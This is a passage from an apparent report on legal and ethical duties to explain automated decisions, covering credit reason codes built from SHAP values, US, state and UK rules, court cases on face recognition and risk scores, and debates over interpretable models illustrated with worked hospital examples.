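Another federal rule covers predictive tools inside electronic health records, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems. Its 2024 HTI-1 rule requires developers that supply such tools within certified systems to give users "source attributes". According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these include who developed and funded the tool, its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether the tool uses particular demographic data. Users must be able to read this information in plain language.

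A doctor could learn from these attributes, often called a model card, that the developer had tested the sepsis program only on adults, but not why the program gave one patient a high score.

A proposed rule called HTI-5 would "fully remove" the model-card requirements, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy. In a comment on the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposal in August 2026, and the change would take effect only with a final rule.

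### Why was the loan refused?

In American law, the clearest duty to give reasons for an individual decision applies to credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

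Lenders met this duty long before deep learning. A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor, so the lender can see where an applicant lost them. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees has no separate points for each factor, but SHAP values can take their place. A lender can turn them into reasons as follows:

1. It chooses the score to explain and a reference group of applicants to serve as the baseline.
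2. It computes a SHAP value for each feature of the rejected application.
3. It adds together the values of features that describe the same thing, such as three columns on missed payments.
4. It sets aside the groups that raised the score and ranks the others by how much they lowered it.
5. It translates the top groups into standard phrases, called reason codes, and prints up to four on the notice.

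Suppose an applicant scores 70 and needs 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the model add up points for four factors. Each SHAP value is then the applicant's points minus the reference group's average:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | SHAP value | Average of those who just passed | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 10 | 32 | −22 | 19 | −9 |
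| Missed payments | 20 | 35 | −15 | 31 | −11 |
| Income | 25 | 33 | −8 | 25 | 0 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | −5 | 27 | −12 |
| Total | 70 | 120 | −50 | 102 | −32 |

If the lender gives two reasons, one will be missed payments. The other will be credit use if the lender compares the applicant with all applicants, or credit history if it compares the applicant with those who barely passed. The commentary allows both comparisons, along with any method that gives substantially similar results. Two lenders with the same model could therefore lawfully send the same applicant different reasons.

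Grouping related columns also affects which reasons the notice gives. Suppose the −15 for missed payments comes from three columns worth −6, −5 and −4. If the lender did not group them (step 3), income would rank second at −8, and a notice with two reasons would omit missed payments.

Marginal replacement is safer here because with conditional replacement the notice could name a feature the lender never scored. The commentary does not require the notice to tell the applicant what to change. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short or why it counted.

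#### What the regulator said and withdrew

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to complex algorithms. It concluded that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too opaque for the lender to identify them easily. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

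In a 2023 circular, the CFPB added that lenders could not simply tick the nearest reason on its sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of particular spending habits, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason to give.

Both circulars were among the 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew on 12 May 2025. The official *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the 2023 one. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. It did remove the regulator's explicit statement that lenders must check their attribution methods. Consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation, according to the NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre.

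### Face recognition and secret scores in court

A defendant can ask for much more than a heatmap. In *State v. Arteaga*, New Jersey police sent a still from a robbery investigation to the New York police, whose face recognition search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs. His lawyers asked for details of the software, its error rates, the database, any edits to the image, and the other candidates with their scores.

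A New Jersey appeals court ruled in his favour in June 2023. It held that the identity, design, specifications and operation of the software, and the databases it searched, were relevant to its reliability. The defence could use this information to challenge the investigation or to suggest that someone else committed the crime. The ruling binds only New Jersey courts. It rests on the duty to disclose evidence that may help the defence, not on any right to an explanation from software.

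A court may accept little disclosure, as in the older case of *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered a prison sentence for which the judge had consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the supplier kept the weighting of the factors secret. The court found no violation of due process because he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and the score had not determined the sentence. It required future reports to warn judges about the secret weighting and other limits.

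#### A proposed rule on AI evidence

Federal courts test the reliability of expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The law is less clear when a party offers a program's output without an expert, for instance through an officer who ran a face recognition system but doesn't know how it works. A committee of judges and lawyers therefore proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same reliability requirements to such evidence.

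In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended no action on the proposal for the time being and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law estimated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The committee's revised draft still suggests how judges might treat an opaque classifier. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. If nobody can explain the process, then under the accompanying note, courts should usually find its reliability unproven. But the party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert show how the developers trained the system and prove, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Courts would also consider whether the validation resembled the case, what records the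 system keeps, whether its output is reproducible, and whether the other side had access to the system.

Under this draft, a party could therefore get an unexplained output admitted if it had good enough evidence of the system's performance. The draft covers only evidence presented at trial, so Rule 707 might never apply if police use a face match to find a suspect and prosecutors then rely on a witness. In that case, the defence would depend on disclosure rulings like *Arteaga*.

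### Colorado and California

Two state regimes for automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. In Colorado, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The new Act covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care if an automated output "materially influences" them. The deployer must send anyone with an adverse outcome a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the Act does not require disclosure of source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

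The statute does not explicitly require that the affected person receive the reasons, but the state's draft rules did. The August 2026 proposal, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), called for the principal reasons "with specificity", together with any score and the data behind it. In one example, a tenant's deposit was higher because of a score of 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, based on rental history and credit score. The standard was not very demanding, since "the applicant's health condition information" also counted as specific. However, a deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would not have complied, as National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) points out. An October draft kept the duty to give principal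 reasons.

Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, and they become final 20 days after publication. Enforcement may start later because the AI company xAI has sued. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask a federal court to block the Act. The attorney general may not enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

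The Act will do little for the people in this report's main examples. It excludes anti-malware software and cybersecurity activities. Organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, which include most hospitals, are generally exempt, and the state's lawyers say the Act does not apply to state and local governments (Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026)). That leaves out city and county police. An employer that used login alerts to decide whom to dismiss might still be covered, because that is an employment decision.

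California's regulations, issued under its consumer privacy law, require more detail but apply to fewer decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a right to learn how the system processed a person's information to generate the output, including the parameters and the output. The rules apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a decision if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. For example, a radiologist who properly reviews an X-ray would take the decision outside the rules. In Colorado, the duty to explain remains after human review if the output still influenced the decision.

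### The United Kingdom after 2025

British law resembles the GDPR more than any American rule does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by purely automated means in more circumstances, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as purely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so rankings should still count if a nurse approves them all without looking at the patients.

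The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. People also keep the right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU court's *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment on what that phrase means came after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. As in the EU, a patient whose radiologist made the diagnosis has no clear claim under these provisions.

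The most detailed official advice is *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2020. It distinguishes six kinds of explanation: the rationale for the decision, who is responsible, which data it used, and what the organisation did about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the system's wider impact. Attributions can help mainly with the rationale. The guidance discusses LIME and SHAP and advises organisations to use an opaque model only if they have considered the risks and can supplement it with suitable interpretation tools. It is not binding, and the Information Commissioner's Office placed it under review after the 2025 Act.

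Police have similar duties under separate provisions, but they may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the leading British case on police face recognition, the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty, partly because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had refused to reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found this understandable but said it did not excuse the force from checking for bias.

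## Is an explanation owed on ethical grounds, or is proof of performance enough?

A hospital can comply with all of these laws and still leave a patient not knowing why it turned her away. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether this wrongs her. Some think that institutions owe people reasons for decisions that affect their lives. Others think that a hospital has done its duty if it has tested its model rigorously and the model works. A third group wants the hospital to use a model simple enough for people to understand directly, so that nobody has to explain an opaque one.

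Suppose that 10,000 patients with a persistent cough want a CT scan, that 200 of them have lung cancer, and that the hospital can scan 1,000. A deep network scores each patient's risk from the medical record, and the hospital scans everyone above a threshold. A woman of 62 falls just below it and receives a letter refusing the scan. Neither she nor the hospital has noticed that her record wrongly lists her as never having smoked and omits her years of work with asbestos.

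### Why people might be owed reasons

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence an institution's rules, plan one's conduct around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. She gives the example of teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs after a secret and complex model scored their performance, and who could find nobody to explain why. People need this ability most in institutions that have power over them and that they can't reasonably avoid, arguably including public hospitals.

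People may need more than evidence of unfair treatment to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. Vredenburgh concludes that decision-makers must also explain why they consider a factor relevant. Applicants can't argue that a factor is a bad indicator if they don't know what it is supposed to indicate.

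Under the right she defends, decision-makers owe people a plain description of the rules and the reasons for them, and people should have free experts to help them use it. The right does not usually include an account of how a model processed one person's data. An Australian welfare programme shows how useful a general description can be. The programme looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they were rightly claiming benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without knowing exactly how their own debts had been calculated.

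If the hospital told the woman with the cough that the model gives smoking history heavy weight, she would have a reason to check that entry in her record. The description would help her less in planning what to do, since she can't change whether she smoked. Advice on what to do also requires facts about the world rather than the model. In medicine, the argument from self-advocacy therefore rests mostly on accountability.

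Another argument for explanation rests on informed consent. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites Chan's view that doctors respect patients' autonomy only if they can explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. A hospital needs no consent to refuse a scan, but the woman still has to decide whether to wait, pay for a scan elsewhere or seek a second opinion. Ankolekar suggests telling patients the system's recommendation, confidence level and relevant weaknesses, along with the alternatives open to them. All of this would help her, and the hospital could provide it without an attribution.

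Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) object that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to an explanation. Self-advocacy requires explanations that are true and that people can check, and they argue that this requirement makes decisions worse when decision-makers, human or AI, have to discover the right criteria as they go. They accept that legality, fairness and trust sometimes justify a full explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) add that cases in which only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision are too rare to support a right.

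Vredenburgh responds to worries about cost by varying the duty with the stakes. If the stakes are low, the right to an explanation does not apply. If a high-stakes decision distributes benefits, such as jobs, a fairly abstract explanation may be enough. If it imposes harms or withholds entitlements, the institution must not use a procedure that gives people no chance to understand its rules. A scan in a public health service looks more like an entitlement than a benefit such as a job.

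Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that the woman could have found the mistake about smoking in a copy of her record. This is true if she reads every entry. But as Buijsman notes, people may accept all the facts and still dispute the reasoning. If the network gave her a low score partly because she rarely sees a doctor, she might want to argue that this is no sign of healthy lungs, but she can't do so unless somebody tells her that it affected her score.

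### Why tested performance might be enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it works, and they are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019, according to Buijsman's summary, that doctors have often lacked a theory of why their treatments work, so they should not hold software to a higher standard. Plausible explanations can even do harm. Surgeons long removed more breast tissue than necessary because a convincing theory predicted that this would stop cancer from returning, and it took clinical trials to show that the theory was wrong.

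Durán and Jongsma, whom Buijsman quotes, hold that a doctor can justifiably trust a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They don't judge reliability by test scores alone. A program that inferred criminality from faces would fail their standard however well it scored, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that explanation techniques can fail for individual patients, which is where doctors want to use them. They recommend rigorous validation, including on external data, as a more direct way to achieve what people hope to get from explanations. They also caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) mentions experimental evidence that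 explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

Validation can be demanding. In organ transplantation, AI may influence who gets a scarce treatment. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) calls for researchers in the field to report results from outside data and for subgroups of patients, and to check calibration, that is, whether two in 100 patients given a 2% risk have the predicted outcome. With such results, the hospital could write the woman a fairly informative letter. If the network's 1,000 scans find 180 of the 200 cancers, 20 remain among the 9,000 patients without a scan, so the hospital could tell her that about one in 450 of them has cancer.

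This figure is correct but could badly mislead her, because most of the 9,000 don't have a false entry about smoking. The comparison with drugs is also weaker here. A doctor who prescribes a drug can see whether the patient improves and change the prescription. When a hospital refuses a scan, nobody may learn that the score was wrong until the patient is seriously ill. Defenders of tested performance can reply that the hospital should audit its records, let patients check theirs, and follow up a sample of the people it turns away. These are good measures, and none requires explaining the network.

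Buijsman's own objection is that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment he cites, people who judged without help whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time, while those helped by a system that was right 86% of the time were right 53.9% of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they usually kept their first answer. In another, 181 recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. But Buijsman concedes that showing people feature importance scores has made little or no difference in such experiments, which fits the trials with clinicians described earlier. His evidence is a good reason to test doctors and software together, and Ghassemi and colleagues could accept that.

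He proposes using the model only to approve cases. At one insurance company, software automatically approves claims with high scores and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Anyone whose claim fails can then get reasons from the person who rejected it. In the hospital, a doctor would review the woman's case without seeing the score and might well ask about smoking and asbestos. However, an insurer can pay every valid claim, whereas the hospital has only 1,000 scans. Each scan that goes to someone else because of the network's score leaves one fewer for the doctor to offer her, so an opaque score would still contribute to the decision to refuse her.

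### Why one might reject opaque models altogether

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that hospitals and courts create the problem by choosing an opaque model in the first place. She wants them to use inherently interpretable models instead. Doctors have long used simple scoring systems, and algorithms can now choose the items and points from data. One approach looks for the model that minimises

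share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where size could be the number of items. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds an item only if this reduces the error by at least one percentage point. An invented system for the CT scan, which offers one to anybody with at least 6 points, might look like this:

| Item | Points | Woman's record | Correct history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 3 | 3 | 3 |
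| Smoked for 20 years or more | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Unexplained weight loss | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coughing up blood | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 9 |

The woman can add up the points, find the false entry and show that she qualifies. Her doctor can see that asbestos is not on the list and argue that it should count. With the network, the doctor would not know whether other entries in her record already reflected the exposure. Rudin finds the same problem with COMPAS, the reoffending score from the *Loomis* case. The score leaves out how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this.

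Models that use fewer factors also give staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 4% for a form with four items.

Rudin's main argument against post-hoc explanations is that they can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and nobody knows when. This is a strong argument against explaining a network with a simpler copy, but it is less decisive against attributions, because an integrated-gradients map can be true of a network without reproducing the rest of it. Many of the problems in earlier sections come from what people infer from such maps. Rudin separately argues that the saliency maps for "husky" and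 "flute" may look almost the same on one photograph, so they can't explain why the network chose one over the other.

She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make suppliers report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Suppliers have little reason to report this accuracy voluntarily, because few customers would pay per prediction for a model small enough to write on an index card.

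### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

For tables of data with meaningful columns, interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so. Rudin reports that three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS. COMPAS is a weak benchmark, though, because experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm. A 2018 credit-scoring contest run by FICO is better evidence. The organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation, but Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model that performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

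Rudin suspects that many models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular hospital will find a simple model that performs as well. In a well-known study of pneumonia deaths, a neural network predicted better than more readable models. But it rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively, and the researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct this. A defender of the network can answer that it correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care.

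Images are harder, since doctors can't assign points to individual pixels. Rudin describes prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and add up the similarities. They have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so users can see which parts matched but not why. In the study of fetal age described earlier, explanations of this kind did not make participants significantly more accurate than predictions alone did.

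There is little recent medical evidence on whether transparency reduces accuracy. Ankolekar writes that demands for transparency can lead developers to sacrifice diagnostic accuracy, but offers no measurements. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that models in studies with explanations outlined tumours no worse than those in other studies. Their average overlap score was 0.916, against 0.891, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the studies with explanations used Grad-CAM, which leaves the network unchanged, so this comparison can't show whether making a network interpretable would reduce its accuracy. Changing the network can reduce accuracy, as adversarial training did in Bhusal and colleagues' study.

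Some institutions may no longer be able to choose an interpretable model. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that many institutions now depend on large language models, which cannot be replaced with a decision tree. A hospital that scored doctors' referral letters instead of tables of data might be in this position.

### Averages and individuals

Suppose the points system would find 170 cancers in the same 1,000 scans where the network finds 180. Anyone who judges by total results will choose the network. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want are difficult or even impossible to extract from such systems.

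Vredenburgh instead asks whether an arrangement is justifiable to each person it affects. The woman can complain that the hospital gave her no way to discover its mistake. But if the hospital switched to the points system, ten more patients would have an undetected cancer, and their complaint would be at least as serious. Concern for individuals therefore doesn't automatically favour explanations.

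If both models found 180 cancers, nobody would have this second complaint, and the hospital would have little reason to keep the opaque one. Much of the ethical dispute therefore depends on whether the two models find equally many cancers, which the hospital could check by testing both on its own patients. Rudin's weaker rule would require suppliers to provide part of that evidence.

### Is a false explanation worse than none?

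Leonelli calls an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases "worse than no explanation at all", because it creates a false impression of transparency. Vredenburgh agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful, but she accepts simplified rules that are only approximately true. Rudin would rather call such approximations summaries or trends than explanations.

Whether a false explanation does more harm than silence depends partly on what patients would do without one. Suppose 100 patients have each been denied a scan because of one false entry in their record. Without an explanation, 30 of them ask for the whole record and find the mistake. With an explanation that names a single entry, all 100 check only that entry. If it is the right entry for 80 patients, 50 more find the mistake than would have without an explanation. If it is right for only 20, ten fewer do. The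 woman with the cough would be worse off if the hospital blamed her age, because she would then have no reason to check the entry on smoking.

Someone who judges by total results would accept any explanation that was right more than 30% of the time. Someone who thinks the hospital owes each patient the truth would object even at 80%, because the hospital would be misleading 20 of every 100 patients about its own decision. The hospital could reduce this conflict by sending the whole record with the explanation and stating how often such explanations are wrong. To state that rate honestly, it would first have to measure how faithful the explanations are.

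## Do attributions meet the legal requirements?

To state how often its explanations are wrong, a hospital needs to know what counts as a wrong explanation. No European statute or judgment gives a complete definition. But the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment and Article 86 of the AI Act contain several separate requirements, and a judge or data protection authority could check each of them:

| Requirement | Source | Possible check |
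|---|---|---|
| True of the model | The procedure "actually applied" (*Dun & Bradstreet*) | Change the factors it names and run the same version of the model again |
| Covers the main elements | Article 86 | Look for unnamed factors that would have changed the outcome |
| Intelligible | Both | Ask people like the recipient what it means |
| Stable | Implied by "actually applied" | Compute it again |
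| Lets the person contest the result | The purpose of the right, according to the Court | Put an error in a test record and see whether people find it |

Stability has the weakest basis in the legal texts, which don't mention it. The argument for requiring it is that if the main reason given changes each time the software runs, it can hardly be what actually determined the model's output.

The last requirement goes beyond accuracy. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) reads the GDPR as requiring information that is understandable and gives people grounds for a challenge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on work by Edwards and Veale, similarly argues that even an accurate attribution is not enough if it gives the person no means of challenging the decision or having a mistake corrected.

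People affected by a decision also need different explanations from the organisation using the system. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues argue in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* that every explanation should be faithful to the model. They add that explanations for the person affected should be easy to understand and suggest what would change the outcome, while those for the organisation should be robust and easy to compare with expert knowledge. They note that scholars dispute whether the AI Act requires explanation techniques at all, since a deployer might be able to comply without them.

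### A refusal in an emergency department

Suppose a man with heart failure arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A triage program gives him 22 points for urgency, and only patients with at least 60 see a doctor at once. The nurse, who nearly always follows the program, sends him home. His blood oxygen was normal only because the ambulance crew had given him oxygen, but his record wrongly says that he was breathing ordinary air.

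To make the explanation easy to check, let the program's score be

10 + 40X + 30L + 20LH.

X is a neural network's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that his chest X-ray shows fluid in the lungs. L is 1 if his blood oxygen is low on ordinary air, and H is 1 if he has a history of heart failure. The program used X = 0.3, L = 0 and H = 1, which gives 22 points. With the correct value, L = 1, he would have had 72 points and seen a doctor at once.

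The hospital wants to explain the score with a ranked list of SHAP values and needs a baseline. It could compare him with a typical urgent patient (X = 0.9, L = 1, H = 0), who scores 76, or with a typical patient who can wait (X = 0.4, L = 0, H = 0), who scores 26:

| Factor | Compared with a typical urgent patient | Compared with a typical patient who can wait |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | −24 | −4 |
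| Oxygen level | −40 | 0 |
| Heart failure | +10 | 0 |
| Total | −54 | −4 |

Both columns divide the difference in score correctly, so both are true in a narrow sense. But anyone who read the second as the reason for the refusal would wrongly blame the X-ray. Even if the network had been certain that there was fluid, he would have had only 50 points.

The second column also fails to cover the main elements, because it shows 0 for the one factor that would have changed the outcome. That factor is at the top of the first column. Neither column includes the threshold of 60 or the nurse. The hospital would have to add both, because Article 86 also requires it to explain the system's role in the procedure.

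A patient might misread "oxygen level: −40" to mean his oxygen was too low. The hospital could avoid this by writing "Your oxygen level was recorded as normal, which made your case seem less urgent." He would remember the oxygen mask and know what to dispute. With the second column, he might pay another radiologist to look at his X-ray, which could not have helped him.

Software can calculate Shapley values exactly for three factors and will get the same answer every time. With hundreds of factors, it has to estimate the values, and the order of the factors may depend on the random seed. Fixing the seed makes the list repeatable but hides the uncertainty, so the hospital should run the calculation several times with different seeds and check that the top factors stay the same.

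Retraining a model can also change which of two correlated features ranks first. This instability does not make an explanation of the current model false, but Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to disclose it.

Suppose the hospital instead sends the man a Grad-CAM heatmap of his X-ray. A court could test whether the map is true of the network by covering the bright area and checking that X falls. The map might pass, and it would look the same each time if the hospital kept the same software and settings. But Grad-CAM shows only evidence in favour of a finding, so the map would highlight the slight signs of fluid that the network detected, although the man wants to know why his case did not seem urgent. He might reasonably take a bright patch on his lung as proof that he was seriously ill.

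The heatmap also cannot show the oxygen level, because that is not in the image. In this case it fails on coverage, intelligibility and contestability, even if it is completely faithful to the network. A radiologist reviewing the case might still find it useful.

### What legal experts thought

Real explanations are harder to read than this example suggests. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. They received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts acted as a bank's in-house legal adviser and judged explanations meant for ordinary customers who had been refused a loan. The bank's model, a collection of decision trees, was right in 81.5% of cases.

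Everyone saw a global SHAP plot, which ranks features by their average importance across all customers. They also saw two of three local explanations:

- a SHAP plot for the individual customer
- two counterfactuals from a program called DiCE
- a pair of rules from a program called LORE, one giving the grounds for the refusal and the other what would have led to approval

The experts found the global plot inadequate for almost every purpose, mainly because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. They were evenly split on whether the local SHAP plot would help a customer contest the decision, and several found it confusing. One suggested that "a plain written text instead of the plot would probably be more intelligible". A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest the refusal. Only four experts saw the LORE rules, and their opinions on how clear the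 rules were varied widely.

Checking whether the decision was lawful and fair was harder. The experts considered both the SHAP plots and the counterfactuals unsuitable for this. In the interviews, some wanted the bank to justify its decision as well as describe how the model reached it. A customer may learn that the length of her employment counted against her without learning why the bank considers it relevant. Attribution methods can't give that reason because it isn't in the model.

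State and colleagues could not say that any of the explanations complied with the GDPR. They recommend combining plots with plain text, and general information about the model with information about the individual case. The study was small, most participants were academics from the researchers' own network, and the researchers acknowledge that some questions were leading. The experts also answered before the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which suggested that counterfactuals might be enough for some decisions. The study still shows that specialists can struggle with explanations that a customer is supposed to understand without help.

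### How SHAP scored 0.80

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) assessed SHAP more favourably in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They scored ten explanation methods against the AI Act, and SHAP ranked first for Article 86, with 0.80 out of 1.

To draft the scores, the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They then compared the ratings with the research literature and changed all of them. One of the three researchers, a legal expert, worked out which properties each article requires. In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must name only factors that influenced the output, leave out only irrelevant ones, be stable and be short. They consider resistance to manipulation partly required and coverage of the model's full rationale not required.

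To get a total, they divide each mark by 5, average the results within three groups, and then average the groups. SHAP has marks of 5 and 5 for faithfulness, 4 and 4 for robustness, and 3 for brevity, so its total is

(1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80.

The table gives this total and four others. The totals for DiCE and LIME follow from the published marks. Anchors and RuleSHAP both produce if-then rules, which RuleSHAP finds using SHAP values.

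| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Total for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues state that the marks are meaningful only relative to the other methods and that the totals don't prove compliance. SHAP's total of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that it meets 80% of the legal requirements. Even a method with none of the required properties would get 0.20, because the lowest mark, 1, is converted to 0.2. The comparison covers only methods that work with any type of model, so it excludes gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. It therefore doesn't support a hospital's use of Grad-CAM heatmaps.

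The ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the weight of each legal requirement by up to 0.2. But they did not vary the marks, and SHAP's lead depends on its full marks for faithfulness. As earlier sections described, SHAP can give zero to a feature that decides the output and credit to one that is irrelevant. Lowering its faithfulness marks to 3 and 3 for this reason would reduce its total to 0.67, just below Anchors. The full marks also assume exact Shapley values, and the researchers acknowledge that estimates can be less faithful.

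None of the seven properties measures whether a person could use the explanation to contest a decision. The legal experts were divided on whether a person could do so with a SHAP explanation.

### Two ideas of faithfulness

Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations in their current form could be appropriate under the AI Act. They rely on the theorems described earlier, which show that such explanations generally reveal nothing substantial about a complex model without further disclosures, even if the developer is honest and computes every value exactly.

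Günther and colleagues disagree with Sovrano and colleagues partly about what faithfulness means. Sovrano and colleagues define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and they give it heavy weight in judging compliance. Günther and colleagues use it in a much weaker sense, in which an explanation only has to be related to the model and not made up. Even an explanation that merely repeats the output is faithful in this sense. If a hospital told the man "you were not urgent because you scored 22 points", that would be true, but he would learn nothing he could use.

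The triage example shows why both definitions cause difficulty. The list that compares the man with a patient who can wait is faithful in the weak sense, because it correctly divides the 4-point difference between them. Whether it reflects the program's reasoning depends on what "influence" means. The oxygen reading did not contribute to the difference between the two patients, but it determined whether the man saw a doctor. If a court takes "influence" to mean determining the outcome, the list omits a decisive factor and SHAP does not deserve a full score.

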